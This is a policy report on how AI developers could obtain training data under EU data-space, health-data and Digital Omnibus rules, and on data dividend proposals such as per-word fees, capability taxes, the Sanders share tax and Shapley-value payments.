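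Most data exchanged through a system like Catena-X is of little use for training a language model. A carbon footprint, for example, is one number per part. Defect records would be more useful, because an AI model could learn from them to predict which parts will fail. But if the terms allow only carbon accounting, the developer would need each supplier's permission to use the data for training. Getting those permissions is manageable for a specialist model built with a few dozen companies, but very slow for a developer who wants trillions of tokens.

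### Training on health data

The health regulation has stricter rules on who must share data and how. A company or researcher will apply to a national health data access body, stating the purpose and the data it needs. If the body grants a permit, hospitals and other holders must supply the data. The applicant normally gets anonymized records, but can get records with names replaced by codes if it shows that it needs them. It must not try to identify patients, and patients can opt out of this use of their records.

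Training an AI model can qualify as a permitted purpose, because the regulation lists training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI systems, as part of health research. The research has to benefit patients, health workers or the health system. The regulation bans uses such as advertising or raising someone's insurance premium. A company that wants to detect tumors on scans should therefore have a good case, but a developer that wants millions of doctors' notes to improve a general chatbot would find it much harder to qualify.

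The user must work in a secure environment, a closed computer system that the access body supervises, and may download only non-personal data. It is unclear whether a trained model counts as non-personal data. Models can memorize parts of their training data, and EU data protection regulators concluded in 2024 that developers cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of planned changes to EU data law, also accepts that sensitive data may remain inside a model.

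An access body will therefore probably have to decide case by case, after testing whether anyone can extract patients' records from the model. A small model that outlines tumors should pass more easily than a large language model trained on written notes, because language models can repeat their training text word for word.

Frontier developers would also have to bring their model into the secure environment, but their largest models need thousands of specialized chips and are among their most closely guarded secrets. They are more likely to bring a smaller model, or to use the data only to test how well a finished model answers medical questions.

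Developers cannot yet use these rules to get training data, because the duty to supply most data for research and similar uses starts in March 2029. Genomic data will become available for research in March 2031. By then, countries will also exchange medical images, laboratory results and discharge reports for treating patients. Finland already runs a similar national system through an authority called Findata.

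### Data labs and the 2025 strategy

In its November 2025 strategy, the European Commission set out to connect data spaces to AI developers. It argued that a shortage of data was holding back European AI and that companies were reluctant to share theirs. Its main response is the data lab, a service that helps developers find, combine and label data, remove personal details and comply with the law. The first labs belong to the AI Factories, EU-backed centers that offer supercomputers to AI developers.

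The Commission gives the example of a company that predicts faults in electric vehicles and needs sensor readings from several carmakers. The carmakers fear revealing trade secrets and breaking privacy or competition law. The lab would find data through the mobility data space, put the readings into one format and remove details about drivers. It would also offer federated learning, which trains a model without collecting the data in one place.

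In federated learning, each carmaker receives a copy of the model, trains it on its own readings and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers. A central computer averages the changes, updates the model and sends out new copies for another round. This suits a small model and a few carmakers better than a frontier model, for which every participant would need powerful computers and each round would require transferring very large files. The changes can also reveal something about the data, so participants often need further protection.

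Participation in data labs is voluntary, and data holders decide who may use their data and for what. This should reassure cautious companies, but it gives companies that see their data as a competitive advantage no new reason to share it. The labs will work best where the main obstacles to sharing are legal uncertainty, cost or incompatible formats.

Competition law is one such obstacle. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, recommended in his report on European competitiveness that companies in the same industry pool training data and be protected from antitrust enforcement when they do. The Commission has offered guidance on pooling and informal advice on individual projects, which is less protection than Draghi recommended.

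EU funding for data spaces is small. Between 2021 and 2024 the Commission invested €336 million in 14 data spaces, an average of €24 million each. The strategy describes further investment of around €100 million from 2026, roughly a fifth of what the recruiter Mercor took in during the first half of that year. The EU money pays mainly for software, rules and coordination, which may make data easier to share, but it does not buy data.

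The Commission also promised to make more than 30 million digitized works from museums, libraries and archives available for AI training by the end of 2026. It does not break this number down by type, and many of the works are likely to be pictures. If one in ten were a book of 100,000 tokens, the books would total about 300 billion tokens, or 2.5 percent of the tokens used to pre-train the open model K2-V2. Scanned photographs and paintings could still help developers of image models, especially if curators have written good descriptions of them.

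EU language projects already offer another 477 billion tokens of text, a collection the strategy calls "comparable to leading AI training datasets". That comparison is misleading for frontier models, since even K2-V2, a less capable model, trained on about 25 times as many tokens. The text is probably more valuable for smaller European languages, where even a few billion good tokens could noticeably improve a model. The Commission also wants to bring public broadcasters and AI developers together to license audiovisual archives, with payment to rightsholders.

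### What is operating now

Some parts of this system already work. Companies have been able to exchange data commercially through Catena-X since 2023. The European Cancer Image Data Space holds anonymized images and annotations, and should include more than 60 million images by 2027. Users of connected products can request data under the Data Act.

There is much less evidence about results. The strategy scheduled the first data labs for late 2025. On its summary page, last updated on 5 November 2026, the European Commission still lists the labs, the €100 million and the 30 million cultural objects as planned. It does not report how many developers have used a lab or how many objects they can download.

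Neither document gives the volume of data that companies share through data spaces or names an AI model trained on it. One reason may be that data passes directly between two companies, so no intermediary can easily add up the total. A Chinese exchange can publish its turnover, even if the figure is unreliable, because it handles or records the sales. A data space could still ask members to report what they exchange.

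The Commission's strategy envisages companies pooling manufacturing data to train "specialised and frontier AI models", but results so far fall short of that ambition. Specialized models are the more plausible result because data spaces organize the narrow industrial records those models need.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is now revising these laws. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package, the Digital Omnibus. One part delayed deadlines in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and has been in force since July 2026. The other part, on data, would repeal the Data Governance Act, the Open Data Directive and a law on moving non-personal data within the EU, and move the rules it keeps into the Data Act. The main rules would then be in two laws, the Data Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that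 the package was pitched as saving €5 billion by 2029.

The data part has moved slowly. Member states nearly agreed on a position in June 2026, but postponed it after a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a statement from the Czech technology association AAVIT. The Council of the EU, which represents the governments, announced agreement on 21 October in *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules* (2026). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and must then negotiate a final text with the Council.

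Besides merging the laws, the package would give manufacturers more reasons to refuse requests under the Data Act. In the June draft, a manufacturer could withhold trade secrets if it showed a high risk that they would reach companies in countries with weak legal protection, or the European subsidiaries of those companies. The manufacturer would have to justify a refusal in writing, and the user could challenge it in court. This new ground for refusal could make it harder for American or Chinese AI developers to obtain machine data through European customers. The package would also let governments demand private data only in public emergencies, instead of in a wider range of exceptional situations.

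### Training on personal data without consent

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to process personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interest". To rely on legitimate interest, the company must have a lawful purpose, need the data for it, and show that people's interests and rights do not outweigh that purpose. AI developers already rely on legitimate interest, but lawyers dispute how far it covers training.

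The European Commission proposed to confirm that AI developers can rely on legitimate interest to process personal data. Member states disagreed for months. Their May 2026 draft deleted the provision, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The June draft restored the idea in an explanatory passage, qualified by "where appropriate", and the October position puts it in a new Article 88bis. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the article lets developers process personal data on this basis to build and run AI, without consent. They must still weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they process, put safeguards in place and respect the right to object.

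The privacy group noyb sees this as a gift to large technology companies. Its *AI* (2026) describes a rule that makes processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, even for chats and posts from decades ago. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, calls it a "digital expropriation of Europeans". Calling the processing automatically lawful goes too far if the balancing test survives, as Cornelißen reports it does. noyb's criticism of the safeguards is stronger. The GDPR already includes the right to object and the duty to take protective measures, so repeating them adds little.

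The right to object is also limited. People have to give reasons related to their own situation, and the company can continue if it has compelling grounds. The Commission originally proposed an unconditional right, but even that would be hard to use, because people usually have no way of knowing which developers hold an old forum comment of theirs that a crawler collected.

The EU's data protection regulators also doubted that the new legal basis was needed. In a joint opinion of February 2026, they asked for clearer rules on the balancing test and the right to object if lawmakers kept the provision, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Spain wanted companies to justify using real people's data and then anonymize it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR should not contain special rules for one technology, according to Ströbele Romero's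 *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

The European Commission replies, in its questions and answers on the package, that clarifying what it expects of companies that train on personal data will safeguard citizens' interests. This is a reasonable point, since vague rules are hard for people to enforce. The provision would probably not give frontier developers much new data, because they already train on crawled pages and users' chats, but it would make that practice legally safer.

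A narrower rule applies to sensitive data, such as health information. A developer could not collect it on purpose under this exception, but could continue training if some remained after serious attempts to filter it out. If the developer later found sensitive data, it would have to delete the data or, if that was technically impossible, stop the data from appearing in the model's answers or reaching others.

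The Council's treatment of coded data could matter more for medical AI. The Commission had wanted to change the definition of personal data. The Council kept the definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) but added an article with part of the same effect. If a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and keeps the key, the files would not count as personal data for a developer that cannot identify the patients, so the developer would not need a legal basis under the GDPR to train on them. If it passed the files to someone who could identify the patients, the GDPR would apply again. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), a report on the Council's agreement, describes the new rules as a way to make AI training easier.

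### Looser rules for data intermediaries

Data intermediaries run the marketplaces and sharing services that match data holders with users. At present they must notify an authority, may not use the data for their own purposes, and must keep the service in a separate legal entity from their other business. The Council's June draft would make these rules voluntary. Intermediaries that met the conditions could apply for an official label and join an EU register, and others could operate without either. Labeled intermediaries would no longer need a separate legal entity, but would still have to separate the service from their other business internally.

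The Commission argues that the strict rules discouraged companies from entering a market that barely exists. The Council also argues in its draft that intermediaries cannot find a sustainable business model under the current rules. An intermediary that could also clean and label data would be more useful to AI developers and could earn more from each customer.

The change creates a conflict of interest, because an intermediary that sells other services has a reason to favor customers who buy them. China's data exchanges already have this problem. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that the reform weakens the structure meant to make intermediaries trustworthy. A voluntary label might preserve enough trust if data holders insist on it, but small holders may not know to ask for it. Parliament's joint draft report of June also contained new rules on intermediation, according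 to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), so the final version may differ from the Council's.

### Charging very large companies more

Under the June draft, public bodies would be allowed, but not required, to charge very large companies more for re-using public data and to set special conditions on how these companies use it. The charges would have to be proportionate and based on objective criteria, such as a company's economic power and its ability to acquire data. Gatekeepers are the obvious companies to count as very large, but an AI developer that is not a gatekeeper might also qualify, because member states could refine the definition.

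The Czech government objected to this last point in comments that the Council of the EU circulated. If each country defines "very large" for itself, a developer could pay extra for maps in one country and nothing for similar maps in another.

Open-data campaigners have a more basic objection, which is that an open license gives everyone the same rights. In *Ανοιχτές άδειες και αποκλειστικές συμφωνίες*, a Greek article on the campaign, ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ (2026) accepts the Commission's aim of making companies that profit from public data help pay for it. But a body that wanted different terms for one company would have to stop using standard open licenses, which would create cost and uncertainty for researchers and volunteer projects too. The terms would also be hard to enforce, since a large developer could get an openly licensed copy from anyone who already had one.

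Four political groups in Parliament, from the center to the left, proposed deleting the provision. The center-right European People's Party proposed keeping higher charges for very large companies but removing the other special terms. That compromise would protect more of the open-license system, but public bodies would still need a way to tell who was downloading their data.

### The dispute over the whole package

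Critics also question how much the package simplifies the rules. EDRi argues that it shifts power toward companies that hold data, because governments could request less data and manufacturers could refuse data to more users. Berjon, a technology policy expert, finds in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that a few provisions really simplify the rules, but that more would work against the Commission's own aims.

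The Commission replies that it wants to cut costs and duplicated rules while keeping the same standards for fundamental rights. That describes the merging of overlapping laws well, but it is a less accurate description of the wider grounds for refusal, because they change who can get data.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's version, although noyb lists Germany as supporting it. According to Cornelißen, Germany's main complaint was that the text still protected trade secrets too weakly. Two weeks before the vote, the Austrian government issued a press release, APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026), asking for clearer rules on trade secrets and easier use of non-personal product data for AI. These two requests conflict, since the machine data that developers want is often what manufacturers regard as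 secret.

Parliament is also divided. Its two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand and Aura Salla, are working through more than 1,500 amendments. Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection. Salla, from the European People's Party, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. She also wants to include European data in trade talks with the United States, so that American companies at least have to pay for it.

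## Data dividends: charging AI companies and paying the public

Some European politicians want American companies to pay for the data they take. Supporters of a data dividend also want AI companies to pay, but most of their plans send the money to the public rather than to particular data holders.

Every data dividend plan must specify what to charge companies for and how to use the money. The two choices are largely separate. A government could tax profits and send everyone the same check, or charge by the word and spend the money on schools. No government has adopted any of the four main charges compared here.

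### California's idea and the 2021 report

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, brought the idea into politics in his February 2019 State of the State speech, when he proposed that consumers "share in the wealth that is created from their data", as Fortune (2019) reported. He asked aides to develop a proposal but did not say whether he meant a tax, a refund or something else, according to the public broadcaster KQED.

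The Berggruen Institute's 2021 white paper, *A Data Dividend that Works*, proposed a tax on "data dependence", the extent to which a business relies on collecting and storing data about its users. Companies would pay per user, above a threshold that exempted all but the most dependent firms. The state would spend the money on education, broadband, public Wi-Fi and savings schemes, according to the institute's announcement. A related plan, the *Data Dividends Working Paper*, added a tax on selling personal data to third parties.

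The number of users is a poor basis for charging AI developers, though it was a reasonable one for companies that relied on targeted advertising. A developer with few customers may have trained on trillions of crawled tokens, while a supermarket with a loyalty card can have millions of users and no AI model.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Data dividend proposals would leave consumers as the ones who pay* argues that customers would bear the cost of such a tax. That is a fair criticism of a per-user tax, because the company owes more for each customer it adds and so has a reason to charge each one more.

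### A fee on every generated word

In June 2023, security expert Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed charging companies $0.001 for each word their AI models generate, with similar fees for images. Schneier estimated in *The AI Dividend* that this would bring each person "a couple hundred dollars" a year.

Raghavan and Schneier (2023) set out the rules on a policy page with the same title. The fee would apply to organizations with more than $10 million in annual revenue, and to foreign providers of any size that serve American users. Each quarter, the Commerce Department would divide the fund, less administrative costs, equally among all US adults. Companies that pay would receive a license to train on public data, but copyright holders could still sue over a model's output.

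A fee of a tenth of a cent per word would come to $750 per million tokens, since a million tokens is about 750,000 words. Tunguz's *The Ads Model Reimagines AI APIs* gives Meta's standard price for its muse-spark-1.3 model as $4.25 per million output tokens, so the fee would be about 176 times that price.

Raghavan and Schneier argue that even a fee 100 times the cost of generating text would be affordable for most uses, because human writing costs so much more than machine writing. This is plausible for a 500-word letter, which would carry a fee of 50 cents, but much less so for an AI agent that writes and tests software, where a job with $4.25 of output would cost about $754. The fee applies where a model first produces words or other tokens, so it may also cover the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If so, the fee for a 500-word letter that took 5,000 words of reasoning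 would be $5.50.

The government could lower the fee, but the dividend would fall with it. A fee of 10 percent of Meta's price would be about 43 cents per million tokens. Paying $200 a year to roughly 265 million adults would cost $53 billion, which would require AI companies to generate 53 trillion words a year at the original rate and about 1,800 times as many at the lower one. Any fixed fee per word would also become a larger share of the price as prices fall. A percentage of revenue would avoid that problem, but a company that gave its model away would owe nothing.

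A product is exempt from the fee only if its developer trained it entirely on private data whose creators explicitly granted the right to use it for AI when they created the data. A developer that licensed nine tenths of its data would pay as much as one that licensed none.

### A tax on capability that a company cannot explain

Nicholas Vincent, a computer scientist who worked on the 2021 report, proposed a charge in June 2026 that does reward licensing. Vincent (2026) presumes that a more capable model has drawn more heavily on the "data commons", his term for shared resources such as Wikipedia, public code, forum posts and records of what people click. The default tax therefore rises with the model's capability. A company could reduce its tax by showing that its model's abilities came from data it licensed or otherwise obtained fairly.

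In Vincent's example, a highly capable AI system earns $10 billion a year in rents, meaning profits beyond what investors need to keep a business going. The government presumes that half of this came from the commons, so $5 billion is taxable. If the company proves that half of the data's contribution to the system's abilities came from licensed or similar sources, the taxable amount might fall to $2.5 billion.

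These figures are the tax base, and Vincent does not set a rate. At 20 percent, the company would save $500 million a year, so it would have a reason to spend up to that amount on licenses and record-keeping, beyond whatever the data itself was worth to it.

To claim the reduction, a company would list its datasets, state how it acquired each one and supply evidence. It would also show how much of each dataset it used at each stage of training, and train experimental models on different mixtures of data to show which data produced which abilities. Independent auditors would review the evidence, and tax authorities would set the rules.

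The last step is the hardest, because the number of tokens in a dataset is a poor measure of how much it contributes to a model. A dataset's effect also depends on the other data the model is trained on. If a model learns to reason from code only because it was also trained on a lot of ordinary text, there is no obvious way to divide the credit between the two.

Vincent accepts that attribution will always be imperfect, that capability is difficult to measure and that the companies might capture their auditors. He also wants synthetic data to be treated the same way as the data it was made from. Otherwise, a company could have a model rephrase crawled pages and claim the result as its own work. He suggests that officials start by sorting evidence into rough tiers instead of calculating exact shares. That seems workable, but it would make the tax bill depend heavily on the auditors' judgment.

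### Half of the company's shares

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on June 18, 2026, rests on a similar argument about data. Its opening findings describe AI as a public resource whose value comes from humanity's books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, also traces AI to "the collective knowledge of humanity".

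The tax would apply to businesses with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI and is unrelated to data. Companies would pay it in newly issued shares until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

In tax terms, the bill is a levy on owning AI companies, so a developer that had licensed all of its training data would owe the same half as one that had licensed none. The bill also covers data centers, advanced robotics, and the chips and equipment used for AI at scale, so a chipmaker would have to give up half of its AI business even if it had never trained a model.

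Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. This implies covered businesses worth about $14 trillion, a figure that probably depends heavily on the chip and data center companies. The bill would allow the fund to pay out 5 percent of its average value each year. That is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans.

The bill does not guarantee the checks. Congress would have to approve the spending, and could use the money for direct payments, health care, education, housing or the environment. The size of such payments can also vary greatly. Alaska's oil-funded dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill's findings.

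It is also unclear where the cash would come from. If it came entirely from company dividends, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would receive as much as the fund. Munis (2026), in *Make AI work for ordinary people*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are not profitable. Asked about this, Sanders replied that Americans could not lose money on shares they had received for free, which is true but does not explain how the government would pay $1,000 a year.

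The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders he agreed that the public should have equity in AI companies but could not support a 50 percent stake. The bill's findings cite OpenAI's proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" and Anthropic's proposal for a sovereign wealth fund.

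### Profit shares for the people who made the data

Anthropic discussed a different arrangement in 2021, soon after its founding, in an internal memo titled "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers". The memo became public as an exhibit in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit that authors brought over the company's use of their books. RadicalxChange, a group that campaigns for shared ownership of data, gives the fullest account in its essay *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026).

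The memo proposed treating a trained model as a kind of company. People whose data was used to train it would hold equity in proportion to their contribution and receive part of its profits. The memo called this "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age". Companies would grant the equity voluntarily at first, then it would become a norm and eventually a legal right. The memo predicted that otherwise creators would restrict access to their work and governments would crack down on AI.

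RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (March 2026) credited the framework to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A later RadicalxChange essay says that the author is unknown, but that notes in the margins show Amodei and two colleagues taking the idea seriously. In one note, Amodei wrote that he expected the industry to reach such an arrangement eventually, "but not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony".

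No AI company has publicly proposed the plan since. RadicalxChange argues that no company can afford to pay for data while its competitors train on the same material for free. Private deals have not produced profit sharing either. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) studied 73 public data deals and found that the documented royalties for creators round to zero. Most of the value went to the companies that aggregate the data, and many of the deals had undisclosed terms.

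RadicalxChange proposes an antitrust exemption that would let writers, artists and other rights holders bargain jointly with AI developers, with binding arbitration if talks fail. American farm cooperatives have had a similar exemption since 1922. Joint bargaining could raise the price of data without a new tax, but it would mostly help people who produce work that a group can represent. Someone who has posted a few hundred forum comments is unlikely to join a bargaining group or earn much from one.

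The table compares the four charges.

| Charge | What the company pays on | Does licensing data lower the bill? | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per word (Raghavan and Schneier) | Words its models generate for American users | Only if all of the data comes with explicit permission | Every US adult, equally |
| Tax on unexplained capability (Vincent) | Part of the profits from capable models | Yes, in proportion to what the company can prove | Public funds, national or international |
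| Share tax (Sanders) | Ownership of the AI business | No | The American public, through payments or services that Congress chooses |
| Profit shares (the 2021 memo) | The profits of each model | The shares themselves are the payment for data | People whose data trained the model, in proportion |

### India's compulsory license and Brazil's data wallets

A compulsory license lets a company use protected work without the owner's permission if it pays a set royalty. In December 2025, a committee convened by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed one for AI training. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and rights holders could not refuse. A government-appointed committee would set the royalties, and a single collecting body would distribute them. The proposal was a working paper published for public comment and did not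 change the law.

The Indian plan is narrower than a dividend because it pays copyright holders, not the public. It would pay nothing for the records a factory's machines produce or the clicks of a shopping site's users. One clear advantage over the 2021 memo is that every developer in the market would have to pay, so none would lose out by paying first. The collecting body would still have to decide how to split the royalties among millions of works.

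Brazil has experimented with paying individuals directly. In 2025 the state-owned technology company Dataprev announced a pilot with DrumWave, an American firm, that would give a small group of people digital wallets for data from their payroll loans. Companies could bid for the data, and the money would go to the person the data described. Because this is a sale, it pays only people whose data attracts a buyer. Loan records are much more useful to lenders than to the developer of a language model, so the pilot tests the payment system more than it tests a market in training data.

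### Why it is hard to pay people by contribution

The 2021 memo and the Indian license both need a way to divide money among contributors. The method researchers discuss most is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It is based on how much each contributor adds when contributors join a project one at a time. Because that amount depends on who has already joined, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order of joining.

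Suppose two datasets, A and B, are identical, and a model trained on either one or both earns 10. Whichever dataset is added first contributes 10, and the other contributes nothing. The two orders are equally likely, so each dataset has a Shapley value of 5.

Yet the developer loses nothing by removing either dataset, because the other can replace it. If it paid for each dataset only what it would lose by removing that one, it would pay nothing for either, although it would earn nothing if it had neither. If it paid for each what that dataset could earn alone, it would pay 20 and lose money. The Shapley value avoids both results, but a buyer that can drop either seller has no commercial reason to pay each of them 5.

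The general formula for contributor *i* among *n* contributors is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

Here S is a group of contributors that does not include *i*, |S| is its size, and V is the value that a group produces. The first bracket is the probability that exactly this group arrives before *i* in a random order, and the second is what *i* adds to the group. The sum covers every possible group. In the example, the group that precedes A is either empty or contains B, each with probability ½, which gives ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

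Economists like the Shapley value because it is the only method that meets all four conditions listed in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026): the payments add up to the total value, equivalent contributors receive the same amount, those who add nothing receive nothing, and values for separate tasks can be added together. Researchers have devised variants that are less sensitive to random variation in a model's results. One of them, Beta-Shapley, drops the rule that payments must add up to the total, according to *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026). A developer looking for bad data to delete can do without that rule, but a government with a fixed sum to distribute needs it.

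The main difficulty is computation. An exact calculation needs the value of every possible group of data sources, and n sources form 2ⁿ groups, so a developer with only 30 sources would have to train more than a billion models. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* samples 64 random orders and trains small stand-in models. For 30 sources this takes at most about 1,900 training runs, which is practical for small models. But small models may not predict how large ones behave, and 30 sources is far fewer than the hundreds of millions of people a public dividend might cover.

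*Computing a Data Dividend* (Bax, 2019) gives shortcuts for calculating the value of each training example in two simple kinds of model. The first sorts cases into categories and predicts the most common outcome in each. Examples with the same outcome in the same category have the same value, so that value needs to be calculated only once. The second predicts the most common outcome among the stored examples most similar to a new case. For this model, the calculation time grows only slightly faster than the number of examples. Neither shortcut works for a language model, because each piece of text adjusts the same huge set of internal numbers and the model keeps no separate examples to count.

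Even a perfect calculation would reward people for duplicating data. If the owner of dataset B submits a second copy under another name, each of the three identical datasets has a value of 3.3, and the owner now collects 6.7 of the 10. Bax warns that paying for data encourages people to supply false or duplicated data with small changes to avoid detection. He describes a partial remedy, the Owen value, which treats everything from one contributor as a group that arrives together. The owner of B and its copy would then get 5 again, as long as the administrator knew both came from the same person. Schneier argues for equal payments for the same reason, because paying people by the word would encourage them to produce "endless drivel", possibly with AI.

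The answer also depends on whom officials count as contributors, a political choice that mathematics can't settle. Mulligan (2026), in *AI distribution and Shapley value*, describes a paper that uses the method to separate what AI companies contribute from what the public contributes through training data and algorithms. Suppose a model is worth 100 with both a company and public data, and nothing if either is missing. Each then has a Shapley value of 50. If officials count public algorithms as a third essential contribution, each of the three gets about 33 and the public's share rises to 67. If they instead split the company into its engineers and its computing power, the public's share falls to 33.

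### What happened when researchers simulated payments

*Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (2019) simulated dividends for ten datasets on subjects such as income, credit, heart disease and product reviews. Vincent, Li and colleagues estimated how much each record changed a model's errors, used the estimates to divide a pot of money, and measured inequality with the Gini index. The index is 0 if everyone receives the same amount and 100 if one person receives everything. The index for US income was 39.1.

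The results depended mostly on the formula that turned the estimates into money. The first formula subtracted the lowest score from everybody's score so that nobody owed money. Where each person supplied one record, it paid most people about the same. The second paid nothing for records that made the model worse. The third paid for any large effect, good or bad, since a harmful record can help a developer find a fault. Under the second and third formulas, payments for some datasets had a Gini index of around 80, and in one case a small group received 25 to 50 times the average payment.

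The payments also differed between groups, although nobody had designed the formulas to favor any group. Under the formula that rewarded any large effect, the median payment to men in the income dataset was 2.5 times the median for women. In the credit dataset, people under 40 received 1.5 times as much as older people.

For product reviews, where one person can write hundreds, inequality came mainly from how much people wrote. Adding up each person's scores before converting them into money nearly eliminated this inequality, leaving a Gini index of no more than 1.6. But if payments are nearly equal, the government could send equal checks and save the cost of the calculation.

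These simulations used small models that sort items into categories, and the paper was a working draft. The estimates were also less reliable for more complex models. Their correlation with the effect of removing a record and retraining was 0.93 for the simplest kind of model and 0.24 for a neural network, the broad type that includes today's language models. Better methods exist now, but a frontier model is vastly larger than the network tested, so precise individual payments are probably still not possible.

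In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, the economist Glen Weyl and the computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez argue that nobody needs an exact price for each record. They are responding to the claim that working out what a piece of data is worth would use up most of its value. According to RadicalxChange, they would estimate the value of all the data from scaling laws, the measured relationship between the amount of training data and a model's performance. They would then divide that sum among kinds of contributor according to each kind's share of the training mix.

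This takes much less work, since developers already measure both things. It could be used to pay groups such as news publishers or programmers, but it does not show how to divide the programmers' share among individuals. Developers also do not currently publish the proportions of their data mix. Plentiful data would make up large shares of that mix, so a small set of exceptional exercises could be underpaid.

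Individual payments are difficult, which is a good argument for paying everyone equally or funding public services, as the 2021 report recommended. Handing out shares would need more care than handing out cash. RadicalxChange points to Russia in the 1990s, when well-connected buyers quickly acquired the shares that citizens had received in former state companies. It therefore wants a collective fund to hold the public's stake.

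### Would a dividend slow AI down?

Critics of the Sanders bill told the news service The Center Square that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push them offshore. Vincent also takes seriously the concern among economists that taxes on computing power, automation or capital could reduce growth and investment.

The four charges would affect growth differently. A fee per word would make every use of a model more expensive, so people would use AI less, including for work that benefits others. Raghavan and Schneier's reply, that machines write far more cheaply than people, is convincing only if the fee is much lower than they proposed. Companies would struggle to avoid the fee by moving abroad, since it would also apply to foreign companies serving American users.

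A one-time tax on shares should not raise the price of each word, and in theory it does little harm to investment if investors believe it will not be repeated. The Sanders bill weakens that argument because whenever a covered company issued new shares, including shares for its employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Raising $10 billion from investors would therefore mean giving the fund another $10 billion in shares, which would be a continuing tax on growth for companies that need a great deal of capital to build data centers.

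Vincent answers that a developer could avoid nearly all of his tax by training only on data it can account for and showing that this data produced its model's abilities. He describes the proposal as a tax on unexplained capability rather than on capability itself. In the near term this distinction matters less than it may seem to, because every frontier developer that has described its sources relies on crawled pages. Most would have to pay, and those with more capable models would owe more.

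### Would the state end up running AI companies?

Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the Sanders bill would create a new system of regulation as well as a dividend. The $1,000 a month in its headline is twelve times what Sanders estimates. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the plan "straight up confiscation of property", according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders' AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026).

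Besides collecting money, the bill would give the government a say in how the companies are run. A seven-member commission, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and place representatives on company boards. The representatives would promote goals such as worker welfare, public safety and environmental sustainability, even where these conflicted with shareholders' financial interests.

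Sanders's supporters can point to several safeguards. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party, and none could own shares in the companies. The commission would have to publish its votes and could not use them to coordinate competitors. The fund could not bail out a failing company. These rules would do more to limit personal corruption than political pressure, since the president would choose the commissioners from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. Participants in RadicalxChange's discussion agreed that the public should share in AI's gains, but worried that a large public fund invites capture and that a public paid to own AI might stop objecting to how companies use it.

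A government that wanted only the money could take shares without votes, or tax profits. Under a third option, proposed by RadicalxChange, each developer would have to set a price for its most capable model, pay a regular fee based on that price, and let an approved buyer take over the model at that price. With a 2 percent annual fee, a developer that valued its model at $100 billion would pay $2 billion a year. It could halve the fee by declaring $50 billion, but would then risk losing the model for half its value.

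The threat of a forced sale discourages the company from understating its value, so no official has to assess it. Taiwan used a similar rule for land from 1954 to 1977, with the state as the only possible buyer. RadicalxChange concedes that the idea suits land better than AI, because the operator willing to pay most for a model may be the one that exploits it most aggressively. Forcing developers to hand over a frontier model would also raise security problems that forced land sales do not.

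### What about contributors in other countries?

People all over the world wrote the text that models train on, but most of these plans would pay only Americans. Raghavan and Schneier reply that American data is the most valuable for models used in the United States, and that other countries can charge their own fees on AI used within their borders. Their argument is reasonable for local news or law but much weaker for mathematics, science and code, which are equally useful everywhere.

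This approach would also pay people according to the size of their country's AI market rather than what they contributed. A Kenyan programmer whose public code improved a model would benefit only from fees collected in Kenya, which would be small.

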